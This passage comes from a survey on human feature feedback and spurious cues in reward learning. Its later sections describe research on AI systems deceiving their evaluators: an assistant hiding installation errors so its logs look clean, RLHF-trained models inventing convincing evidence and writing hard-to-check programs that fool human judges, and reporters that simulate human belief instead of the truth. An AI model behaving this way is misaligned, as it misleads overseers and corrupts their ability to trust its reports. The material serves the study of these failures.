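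Environments take a lot of work to reconstruct if nobody recorded them. Delzer and Bender tried to recover group labels by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced the model's decisions. This gave no usable labels in four of nine settings, including both settings where the cue was gender. Steinmann and colleagues describe an option that takes less work, in which people label a small set of examples and a classifier trained on that set then labels the rest.

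Tuning needs examples in which the cue fails, and these are scarce when the cue is strong. Delzer and Bender usually had two validation images for each rare group, so a single image changed that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. Group DRO sometimes did better with the less accurate recovered labels than with the true ones, which suggests that chance strongly influenced which settings were chosen.

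The methods added little computation in the image tests. On Waterbirds, Alavi's ordinary training took 0.09 hours per run, compared with 0.10 with the penalty and 0.17 with exact edits. Generating edits with large models takes far more computation.

Augmentation also requires people to check the copies. If someone inspects 50 random copies and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5.8% of all copies are wrong. That bound is too loose for the bird photographs, where the tolerance was about 3% with only the background removed. Confirming an error rate below 3% at the same confidence requires checking about 100 copies for each kind of edit and finding no errors.

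## What do people get wrong or fail to notice?

Feature lists, stated reasons and hand-edited copies all depend on people being right about what matters, but people sometimes name the wrong feature or overlook a cue.

### Reasons that do not match the choice

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people favoured those further to the right: 12% picked the first pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the fourth. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have affected their choice.

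Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that this experiment proves less than it seems to. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse, they did choose based on perceived quality, and position only affected how they compared the pairs. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had earlier argued that people report their thoughts fairly accurately while doing a task, but much less accurately when asked afterwards for causes. An annotator who talks through a comparison may therefore give more accurate reasons than one who fills in a box at the end.

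Experiments on *choice blindness* test people's stated reasons more directly. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. In the others they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a detail that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 with an interviewer who helped some participants recall the moment of choosing, and those participants detected 80% of the swaps. Better questions can thus help people recall much more about their choices, but hiring a trained interviewer for every comparison would be expensive.

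A stated reason that omits the true cause of a choice can be harmless to a reward learner. If someone chose the second of two answers partly because of the order, but says they chose it for its accuracy, they have still named something they want. The reason does harm when the learner uses it to explain a label that something else produced. ReCouPLe, for example, trains the part of the reward along the stated reason to predict the choice. If the two answers were equally accurate, the network has to learn to treat some other difference between them as accuracy.

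A second problem is that people may make up a reason from whatever is in front of them, as choice blindness suggests. Someone looking at the large red box they have just picked may well praise its colour, even if colour played no part in the choice.

A reward model that scores each answer separately never receives their order. For a model that reads both answers at once, engineers can easily deal with order effects through augmentation, by adding a copy of every comparison with the order reversed. An invariance penalty would help only if the bias toward the second answer differed between batches. The penalty doesn't use people's reasons for their choices, so invented reasons can't affect it.

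### Wrong beliefs about how the world works

People can also report their reasons honestly but be wrong about the facts. A chatbot's false answer may look right to them, or they may misjudge what an action will lead to. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested the second kind of error in a randomised trial with 211 people, most of them undergraduates.

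Participants planned routes for a cartoon elf across a grid with holes in it. The goal was always to reach a cookie without falling in. The researchers first assigned each person to maps that showed either dry grass or ice. They then gave a random half of the participants a message that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were safe, and the other half a message that the ground was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Nobody saw the elf walk, so nobody could find out whether the message was true. Each person then gave three kinds of feedback:

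- *Preferences*: choosing between two routes.
- *Corrections*: dragging points on a planned route to change it.
- *Off-switch interventions*: placing up to five obstacles, each of which stopped the elf and forced it to plan again from there.

The researchers measured how closely the resulting routes followed the best route for slippery ground and the best one for stable ground. The table gives the difference between the two messages in standard deviations.

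| Maps | Effect of the message on perceived risk of slipping | Effect on feedback through that perceived risk (95% interval) | Remaining effect on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1.33 | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.48 |
| Ice | 0.92 | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) | 0.66 |

The last two columns add up to a shift of about one standard deviation on both kinds of map. The type of feedback made no detectable difference, so switching from preferences to corrections would not have avoided the problem.

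The total is the most secure result because the researchers randomised the message. They did not randomise the belief, so the split between the two columns could be wrong if something else affected both the risk ratings and the feedback. Some participants may also have gone along with the message, although the researchers worded it as a description of the ground, not an instruction. The task was a simple grid, and the two messages were far more extreme than most real misunderstandings.

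A reward learner could misread such feedback. In the researchers' scoring, each step loses 1 point and falling into a hole loses 100, and on slippery ground the elf slips with probability 1/3 from a square next to a hole. Ignoring discounting, someone who believes the warning expects to lose about 33 points on each edge square and would accept a detour of some 30 steps to avoid one. When the ground is actually stable and the learner assumes the person knows this, it can explain the detour only as a dislike of the edges themselves. The learned reward then penalises edges, and a robot trained on it takes long detours around safe ground. Shaheen and colleagues cite 2020 work by Gong and Zhang in which ignoring a person's mistaken beliefs could lead a learner to infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

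Asking people for their reasons would not reveal the error, because "it stays away from the edge" is a sincere and accurate account of why they chose as they did. Letting them watch the outcome might help, but a cautious person may stop the robot before it reaches the edge and so never see anything that could correct the belief.

An invariance penalty could correct the mistake if only some groups held it. In this trial, edge squares would matter to one message group and not the other, so a penalty that treated the groups as environments would push the weight on edges towards zero. It would do the same if the warning were true and only half the people had heard it. If everyone shared the belief, the penalty would leave it in place. Data augmentation could remove it by labelling routes that differ only in their distance from the holes as ties, but then whether the reward is correct depends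 on whether the engineer is right about the ground.

### What an inexact reason does

Reasons can also be roughly right. Suppose the preferred box leads by 1 in size and by 1 in colour, a difference of (1, 1). ReCouPLe keeps the part of this difference that lies along the reason's direction. If the reason is purely about size, that direction is (1, 0), and the part kept is (1, 0), which has no colour component.

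Now suppose the reason's direction is (0.8, 0.6), perhaps because the annotator wrote "the big red one", or because the language model's vector for the sentence mixes the two ideas. The projection is then

$$\big[(1,1)\cdot(0.8,0.6)\big]\,(0.8,0.6) = 1.4\,(0.8,0.6) = (1.12,\ 0.84)$$

and colour is back, at three quarters of the strength of size. The remainder is (1, 1) − (1.12, 0.84) = (−0.12, 0.16). The equality variant of ReCouPLe trains the reward to ignore the remainder, which for a linear reward means −0.12w₁ + 0.16w₂ = 0, or w₂ = 0.75w₁. The term that should remove colour now holds its weight at three quarters of the weight on size.

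The table shows the effect for several reasons, with the weights scaled so that the large red box always leads by 2.

| Direction of the reason (size, colour) | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Probability of preferring the large box, training colours | The same, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0.98, 0.20) | (1.66, 0.34) | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (1.14, 0.86) | 0.88 | 0.57 |
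| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.86, 1.14) | 0.88 | 0.43 |

A small error does modest damage, and the model still ranks the large box first as long as the reason points more towards size than towards colour. This case is idealised, because ReCouPLe's network learns its own features instead of starting with fixed axes.

A different error occurs when each reason is clear but some are wrong. The method of Peng and colleagues swaps the values of every unmentioned feature and keeps the label. Suppose people prefer the large red box to the small blue one in 88% of comparisons because of its size, but a share e of them name colour as the reason. When someone chooses the large red box and names size, the method adds a comparison in which a large blue box beats a small red one. If they name colour, the small red box wins instead. With e = 10%, the large blue box wins about 80% of the new comparisons, and the best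 weights are 1.71 for size and 0.29 for colour. With e = 25% they are 1.40 and 0.60. At 50% the two weights are equal, so the learner gets no information from the reasons about which feature matters.

More data would not shrink the 0.29, because it follows from the mixture of right and wrong reasons. Swapping the colours in every comparison, whatever reason people gave, would still remove the colour cue, but someone has to be sure that colour is irrelevant. An invariance penalty works only if the strength of the colour cue varies between warehouses.

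### Guarantees for an imperfect teacher

Some theoretical results bound the damage that wrong features can do when a teacher corrects a classifier one example at a time. In *discriminative feature feedback*, the learner predicts a label and justifies it by pointing to an earlier example with that label. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and a feature that separates the two examples. For instance, if the learner calls a dolphin a fish and points to a halibut, the teacher can answer that the halibut has gills and the dolphin does not.

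The theory assumes that all examples fall into m groups, each with a single label, and that some feature separates any two groups with different labels. The learner keeps a list of rules and adds a condition to a rule whenever the teacher corrects that rule. Each correct condition separates the rule's group from at least one other group, so a sound rule never needs more than m − 1 conditions. With a perfect teacher, the number of mistakes therefore grows with m² and doesn't depend on the number of features.

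Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, allow the teacher to make arbitrary errors on up to k examples. One could treat every error as correct and invent extra groups to fit it, but with d features this can take up to m + dk groups. For ten groups, 1,000 features and ten errors, that is 10,010 groups, and the number of mistakes can grow with its square. Their algorithm instead adds a condition only after the teacher has named the same feature more than s times for the same rule, where s is the largest number of errors that repeat one wrong feature. It also deletes rules that attract too many different corrections. The number of mistakes is then at most

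$$(m+k)\big((s+1)(m-1)+k+2\big)$$

*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) presents a simpler algorithm with a better guarantee. It accepts every condition immediately and deletes any rule that reaches m conditions, since a sound rule cannot get that long. An error can spoil at most one rule, and a spoiled rule makes at most m mistakes before the algorithm deletes it. The algorithm makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes in total. The table applies both formulas to ten groups.

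| Teacher's errors (k) | 2020 bound, no wrong feature repeated (s = 1) | 2020 bound, same wrong feature every time (s = k) | 2022 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 2,220 | 190 |
| 50 | 4,200 | 30,660 | 590 |

The gap matters even more when examples arrive at random and a fixed share of them are errors. The 2020 guarantee allows a long-run mistake rate of up to about m² times the share of errors, where m is the number of groups. With ten groups and 1% errors, that limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Sabato gives an algorithm whose mistake rate falls to the share of errors.

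These guarantees cover scattered errors. If every teacher makes the same systematic mistake, such as treating all edge squares as dangerous, the mistake fits into a group of its own and no longer counts as an error. The algorithm then learns the misconception, and the bound implies that it will do so quickly.

Few experiments on feature feedback gave people the chance to make such errors, so it is hard to say how often they do. No people gave feedback in the tests of ReCouPLe and counterfactual knowledge distillation or in the theory of discriminative feature feedback. People took part in the tests of feature traces, similarity queries and comparisons by feature, but the researchers had told them which features mattered. Of these seven kinds of feedback, only the marked passages in text came from people who had to decide for themselves what was relevant.

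### Cues that nobody mentions

A person can answer every question correctly without mentioning a cue that nobody suspected. Engineers often hope to find such cues with *explanation methods*, which summarise what a trained model based a prediction on. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this works with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before.

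The researchers planted a cue in the training images for one class, so that the model learned to rely on it. The cue was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as cue-reliant if adding the cue to images that it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into the linked class. Participants then judged classifiers of dog breeds with one of four displays:

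- *Predictions only*, as a control.
- *SmoothGrad*, a map of the pixels that most affect the prediction.
- *TCAV*, a score for how strongly a class depends on a concept that someone has defined with example images.
- *Influence functions*, a ranking of the training images that most affected the prediction.

The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible cues. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

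| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Cue-reliant model, no warning | Cue-reliant model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no display led people to reject the cue-reliant model, though SmoothGrad and TCAV raised some doubt, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3. With influence functions, the rating was the same for both models. Among people who were warned, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the cue-reliant model, and TCAV can test only concepts that someone has already thought of. The ratings also don't show whether anyone identified the right cue, since a person can distrust a model for the wrong reason.

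Part of the trouble is that pixel-map explanations can miss a cue or highlight one the model doesn't rely on. Adebayo and colleagues measured how well four kinds of map matched the true location of a cue in hand X-rays, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for a text tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 for blur. On dog images with a tag, they scored about as high for models that did not rely on the tag (0.73 to 0.81) as for models that did (0.71 to 0.88). These image models were small by present standards, but Delzer and Bender still had trouble recovering cue labels from such maps in 2026.

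As with the ImageNet watermark, an invariance penalty could have stopped the model from relying on the tag or the blur without anyone noticing the cue, if the cue's strength had varied between sources of images. People could have done the same by replacing only the dog in the pictures. Engineers who routinely blur training images might also have weakened the model's reliance on the blur by luck.

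### Showing people the model's errors

People did better when they could look at a model's mistakes. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, recruited 26 people online who had some programming experience but not necessarily any knowledge of machine learning. The Clarify interface shows one class at a time, such as waterbirds, with the photographs the model classified correctly beside those it got wrong. The participant completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". For a bird classifier, a typical answer was "forest".

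The system turns the phrase into new training weights in three steps.

1. CLIP, a model trained on matching pairs of images and captions, converts the phrase and each photograph into vectors. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well they match.
2. A threshold on this similarity splits the photographs of the class into those that match the phrase and those that don't. The system can choose the threshold that best separates the model's errors from its correct answers. It reports the quality of that split as 2 × (accuracy − 0.5), where 0 means that the phrase is uninformative and 1 means that it predicts every error, and the participant can try other phrases.
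3. The same phrase and threshold split the *training* photographs of that class into D₊, which match, and D₋, which do not. The system then retrains the model's final layer to minimise the larger of the two average losses:

$$\max\big(L(D_+),\ L(D_-)\big)$$

Suppose 5 of 100 waterbird photographs show a forest and have an average loss of 2.0, while the other 95 have an average loss of 0.1. Ordinary training gives each photograph 1% of the weight, so the overall loss is about 0.2 and the forest photographs have little influence on training. The new objective uses the higher of the two group averages, 2.0, and puts all the weight on the five forest photographs, 20% each, until their average loss drops below that of the others. The weight then moves to the other 95. Nobody labels individual images, and participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset.

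The table shows accuracy on two standard tasks, recognising waterbirds and recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities. All the results come from retraining only the final layer of the same CLIP network.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Blond hair, worst group | Blond hair, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary, classes weighted equally | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
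| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO, cue labels for every image | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

The best participant's phrase did about as well as labelling the cue in every training image. The average participant's phrase raised accuracy on the worst group of birds by 6 points but lowered average accuracy by 12. For blond hair, about two thirds of the improvement over ordinary training came from weighting the classes equally, which needs no feedback. The figures for the average participant are also somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues kept each person's best phrase as judged by accuracy on the worst group, which a user who didn't already know the groups couldn't measure.

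For the celebrity photographs, many participants typed "men", which matches the known cue of gender. Others noticed that the model often failed on people with bleached or dark blond hair, groups that nobody had listed. These are useful discoveries, but dark blond hair lies close to the boundary of the label, so the model may have been struggling with the intended feature there rather than relying on a cue. Some phrases were useless, such as "birds" for a bird classifier, and some participants could find only large and obvious objects.

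Lee and colleagues then used the interface themselves on ImageNet and described 31 groups on which a model did badly. For example, the model recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed them on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. Bias-to-Text, an automatic method, ranks words from captions of the misclassified images, but its top ten included the researchers' phrase for only 5 of the 31 classes. Retraining on its top words did not help. Several of the 31 phrases, such as "pink velvet" and "black minivan", describe varieties of the object rather than something that accompanies it.

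The two user studies can't be compared directly, since one asked people to rate a model and the other asked them to describe its errors. Still, sorting the errors let Clarify's participants compare cases where the cue worked with cases where it failed, which the explanations did not. The interface therefore needs data that includes both kinds of case. The standard validation photographs for the waterbird task include many birds on the wrong background because the dataset's designers put them there. If every large box in the data were red, the model would make no errors and the interface would have none to show. An invariance penalty would fail there too, and repainting the boxes would help only someone who already suspected that colour was the cue.

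### Cues that people cannot perceive

Some cues are invisible even to experts who know what to look for. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, although clinicians cannot. Given two randomly chosen patients, one of a given race and one of another, the models gave the first a higher score for that race with probability 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from several sources, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55 and the pattern of diseases 0.61, so neither accounted for the result. The models could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that they no longer looked like X-rays to people, and from every part of the body the researchers examined.

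In 2024, William Lotter traced part of models' ability to predict race from chest X-rays to how hospitals take and process the images. In two large X-ray collections, technical settings influenced the models' predictions of race, partly because the settings differed between groups of patients in the original data. Correcting for these differences without using patients' race reduced a known bias in which models missed disease more often in underserved groups. A network's ability to predict race shows that the information is available to a diagnostic model, but doesn't prove that the model uses it.

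No clinician could name, trace or mark the cue to a patient's race in a chest X-ray. Marking the relevant part of the image can exclude a watermark that nobody noticed, but it would not exclude this cue, which is present in the lungs as well as around them. An invariance penalty can act on the cue without anyone perceiving it, if race is linked to the recorded diagnosis more strongly at some hospitals than at others. But a network can often tell which hospital took an X-ray, and it can use that information to avoid the penalty.

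Engineers can use augmentation against a cue they can't see if they know how it enters the image. For example, randomly varying the contrast and field of view would weaken any part of the cue that those settings carry. Asking an image generator to change a patient's apparent race and nothing else is much riskier, because no clinician could check whether the edit had worked or had also altered the signs of disease.

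Preference data for chatbots may contain similar cues, such as the writing styles of particular language models. An annotator comparing two answers may be unable to tell which model wrote which, but the engineers usually have a record. They could treat each pair of source models as an environment, or have a single model rewrite both answers in one style, though rewriting might change what the answers say.

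## Does human feature feedback work on tasks that people cannot do?

The clinicians who cannot see a patient's race in an X-ray can still find out later whether the patient had pneumonia. On other tasks, the people who supply the labels cannot tell whether the answer is right. How much feature feedback can add then depends on how much of the task is beyond them. They may be able to judge the result without knowing which features led to it, judge only pieces of the work, or judge neither the pieces nor the whole.

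### Results that people can check

Chess labels are reliable because they record who won, which anyone who knows the rules can see. But even strong players cannot list everything that makes a superhuman program's moves better than theirs, so their list of relevant features would be incomplete. A learner that treated every unlisted feature as irrelevant, as Peng and colleagues' method does, would discard whatever the program had discovered. People can still identify features that don't matter, such as the colour of the felt under the pieces.

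People can sometimes learn the missing features too. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activations for concepts, represented as directions that separate the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only concepts that were new, meaning typical of AlphaZero's games but not of human ones, and teachable, meaning that a weaker version of the network could learn them from example positions. Four grandmasters tried positions that illustrated these concepts and studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and all four then did better on new positions.

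The study had four participants, so it shows that such learning is possible but not how often it would work. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without a definition of the concept. Someone who learns this way may be able to recognise a feature without being able to name it, so similarity queries or feature traces would suit them better than a written list. The grandmasters also had good reason to trust AlphaZero as a teacher, because it wins. If a network's concepts came from labels that people had got wrong, the same procedure could teach people a correlated cue.

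### Work that people see only in part

An evaluator who reads the log of a software assistant's work sees only some of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what a reward model learns from such an evaluator. In the paper's model, the evaluator sees an observation, forms beliefs about what could have produced it, and prefers the option with the higher expected reward under those beliefs. Standard reward learning ignores these beliefs and treats each choice as if it were based on what actually happened, so the reward model learns how good events look to the evaluator.

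In one of their examples, the assistant has to install some software and can suppress the error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0, and half of all attempts succeed. When the log is empty, the evaluator assigns probability p to the assistant having hidden a failure and 1 − p to it never having tried.

| Behaviour | True expected reward | Expected reward as the evaluator sees it |
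|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, and hide any errors | 0 | 3 − 3p |
| Do not try | 0 | −6p |

Hiding errors gets the highest learned reward unless the evaluator attributes a silent log to a hidden failure with probability p > 5/6.

An evaluator can also be too suspicious. If it doubts that a silent log means success, the assistant does better by printing long reports that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification* and the hiding of errors *deceptive inflation*. They prove that when the same events always produce the same observation, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward but not for the true one must show at least one of these faults, compared with a truly optimal policy.

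One remedy is to build the evaluator's beliefs into the learning method. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where standard reward learning failed. It produced the optimal policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The evaluator was a program whose exact beliefs were given to the learner, but nobody could provide a real person's exact beliefs.

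Even if we know exactly what the evaluator believes, we may not be able to determine the reward. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, we can infer only their average reward from the evaluator's choices. An average of 6 is consistent with a reward of 6 for both, but also with 0 for leaving the messages on and 12 for switching them off. A policy trained on the second set of rewards would learn to switch them off.

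Feature feedback can work where comparisons cannot, because the evaluator only has to know that a feature matters and does not have to observe it. For example, an evaluator can say that switching off error messages is bad without ever catching the assistant doing it, and a simple program can search the assistant's commands for it. But this protects only against the features on the evaluator's list. An assistant that sends its errors to a file nobody opens would satisfy a rule against switching them off.

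### Looking right and being right

The hardest case is when people can judge neither the answer nor the features behind it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a vault that holds a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and people watch the predicted video to decide whether the actions are good. Some actions would put a fake diamond in front of the camera. The network must represent the fake somehow to predict the video correctly, so the researchers want to train an extra part, the *reporter*, to answer questions about what the network represents.

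The reporter trains on situations so simple that people are sure of the answers. At least two reporters fit this data perfectly. The *direct translator* reads the answer from the network's own information about the diamond. The *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the video would answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contain no such cases.

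On tasks that people cannot do, the intended feature is being right, and the correlated cue is looking right to the judge (the *judge-approval cue*). The argument that feature feedback and invariance penalties cannot remove this cue assumes that it predicts the labels at least as well as the truth does, that the judge cannot name it, and that it is equally strong in every environment.

When the labels are people's verdicts, the premise about prediction is nearly true by definition, because a verdict records how the answer looked. If the judges never err, approval and truth predict the labels equally well, and any error makes approval the better predictor. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by comparing people's verdicts on computer programs with two automatic scores. The verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with a score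 for whether the program really worked, meaning that it passed every test in a benchmark. They had a correlation of 0.59 with a score that checked only the two easiest tests, which is close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

The premise fails when the labels come from somewhere else, such as the result of a chess game. It also doesn't determine what a network learns, since the truth might be easier to represent than what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues looked for a training penalty that would guarantee that the network learns to report the truth. Penalising complexity might rule out a human simulator, which has to contain a model of a person, but if the predicting network is complicated enough, a translator of it may have to be more complex than that model. They found counterexamples to each penalty they considered, and Christiano put the chance that a solution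 for the worst case exists at about 50%. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to rewarding reporters for answers that are hard to predict, in which the reporter uses the network's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video.

These arguments are about networks that could exist, and there is some evidence that real ones can be easier to read. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) trained language models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. It then trained a *probe*, a small classifier on a model's internal activations, with correct labels for easy questions. On harder questions, the best probe closed about 75% of the gap in detecting correct answers between the prompts with Bob and those without. A probe trained on cases that people can judge can therefore detect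 something close to the truth on harder ones, at least when the false answers follow a simple planted rule.

### Training a model on approval

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained to produce answers that people approve of. One language model answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (about 4,000 words) and argued for its choices. Another wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the first model's answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

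The reading model was trained in two versions. The reward model for one had learned from earlier human judgements of such arguments, and the reward model for the other had learned from general comparisons of chatbot answers. The programming model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests, a stand-in for the simple tests that people had written in a pilot study. The table shows rates before and after this training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

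| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The last column compares wrong answers with wrong answers, so it can't be explained by the model fixing its obvious mistakes. The programming evaluators kept up their effort, spending slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less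 often, so the flawed reward is the likely cause.

The programming result partly follows from the design, because the reward copied a known weakness of the evaluators. The result with chatbot comparisons is harder to dismiss, since developers commonly train on such data. The models had seven billion parameters, which is small by present standards. The evaluators were limited mainly by time. Untimed readers had established the correct answers to the reading questions, so people could do that task.

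Probes did little to help the evaluators. A probing method that had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour in another model almost perfectly (99.3 on a scale where 50 is guessing) did little better than guessing on the programs that approval training had produced. The method used different training data from the probe in the experiment with Bob, so the results don't contradict each other. But success on planted falsehoods is weak evidence that a probe will detect falsehoods that arise from training on approval.

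### Can the judge name the cue?

A judge fooled by an answer cannot name what fooled them, because once they notice that the answer merely looks right, it no longer looks right to them. But people who have the correct answers can describe what fooled the others. Wen and colleagues found that after training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. The programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the wrong programs passed.

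An engineer could therefore add "cites a statistic" to a list of features that should not earn reward by themselves. Asking the judges for their reasons would have reinforced this feature instead. One evaluator approved a wrong answer and gave its invented figures as the reason, and a method like ReCouPLe would have trained the reward to increase with that feature. The list covers only the tricks that someone has found, though, and further training on approval can produce others.

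Christiano and colleagues consider a way to label tricks that observers would miss. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then supplies the correct label, since that person knows what the actions were for. This is data augmentation with examples that look right but are wrong. It rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an unusually thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could have devised. Such a reporter gets all of these examples right and still fails on a trick that relies on physics no person understands.

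### Judges of different strength as environments

If similar people label every batch, approval predicts the labels equally well in each batch, so an invariance penalty has no variation to act on. In Wen and colleagues' three settings, the error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual evaluators, so the models were exploiting weaknesses that most evaluators shared.

Judges who differ in strength might provide the missing variation. Wen and colleagues did not test this, and say they studied only evaluators of similar ability. To see what a penalty would do, suppose novices label one batch of comparisons and experts label another, and everyone picks the answer that looks right to them. Both groups would choose correctly in 70% of comparisons, only the experts would in 20%, and neither would in 10%.

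| Feature | Agreement with novices' labels | Agreement with experts' labels | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is right | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Looks right to novices | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Looks right to experts | 80% | 100% | 90% |

Ordinary training on the pooled labels would favour either novice or expert approval over the truth. A penalty would count against all three features, including truth, the intended one, because experts follow the truth more closely than novices do. One combined score avoids the penalty. It favours an answer only if the answer looks right to both novices and experts, and otherwise rates the two answers equally. Whenever it favours an answer, it agrees with the label in both batches.

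The resulting reward is right in 70% of comparisons, undecided in 20% and wrong in 10%. Training on the experts' labels alone would give 90% right and 10% wrong. The penalty discards what the experts add and keeps the errors that everyone makes. The comparisons on which the groups disagree are valuable as corrected labels, not as evidence of instability. Using the expert's verdict there removes the novices' approval cue but not the experts' approval cue.

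Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the same trick fools all of them, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

### Searching for answers that are logically consistent

If human labels carry the judge-approval cue, one option is to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They take a yes-or-no question, append "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and record the language model's internal activations for each. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and do the same for "No", so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives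 each copy a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalizes the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to everything, which gives a loss of 0.25, whereas probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01.

On ten data sets, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. In a more relevant test, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before each new one, which can lead a language model to answer wrongly too. This strongly affected only one model. The accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

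The consistency requirement excludes very little. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it. For example, a probe that gives (1, 0) to questions with an odd number of words and (0, 1) to the rest has a loss of zero. Whether training finds such a probe depends on which features are prominent in the activations. To make one prominent, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and many of the probes sorted the reviews by the added word instead.

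A second experiment is closer to the problem with judges. The researchers added a sentence saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the text described Alice's general attitude without stating her opinion on each example, and almost half the probes still learned her opinion on the relevant topic. Anyone who thinks "Yes" is right also thinks "No" is wrong, so a judge's opinion is as consistent as the truth. A language model that has learned to predict what people will approve of therefore contains a feature that this search could find instead of knowledge.

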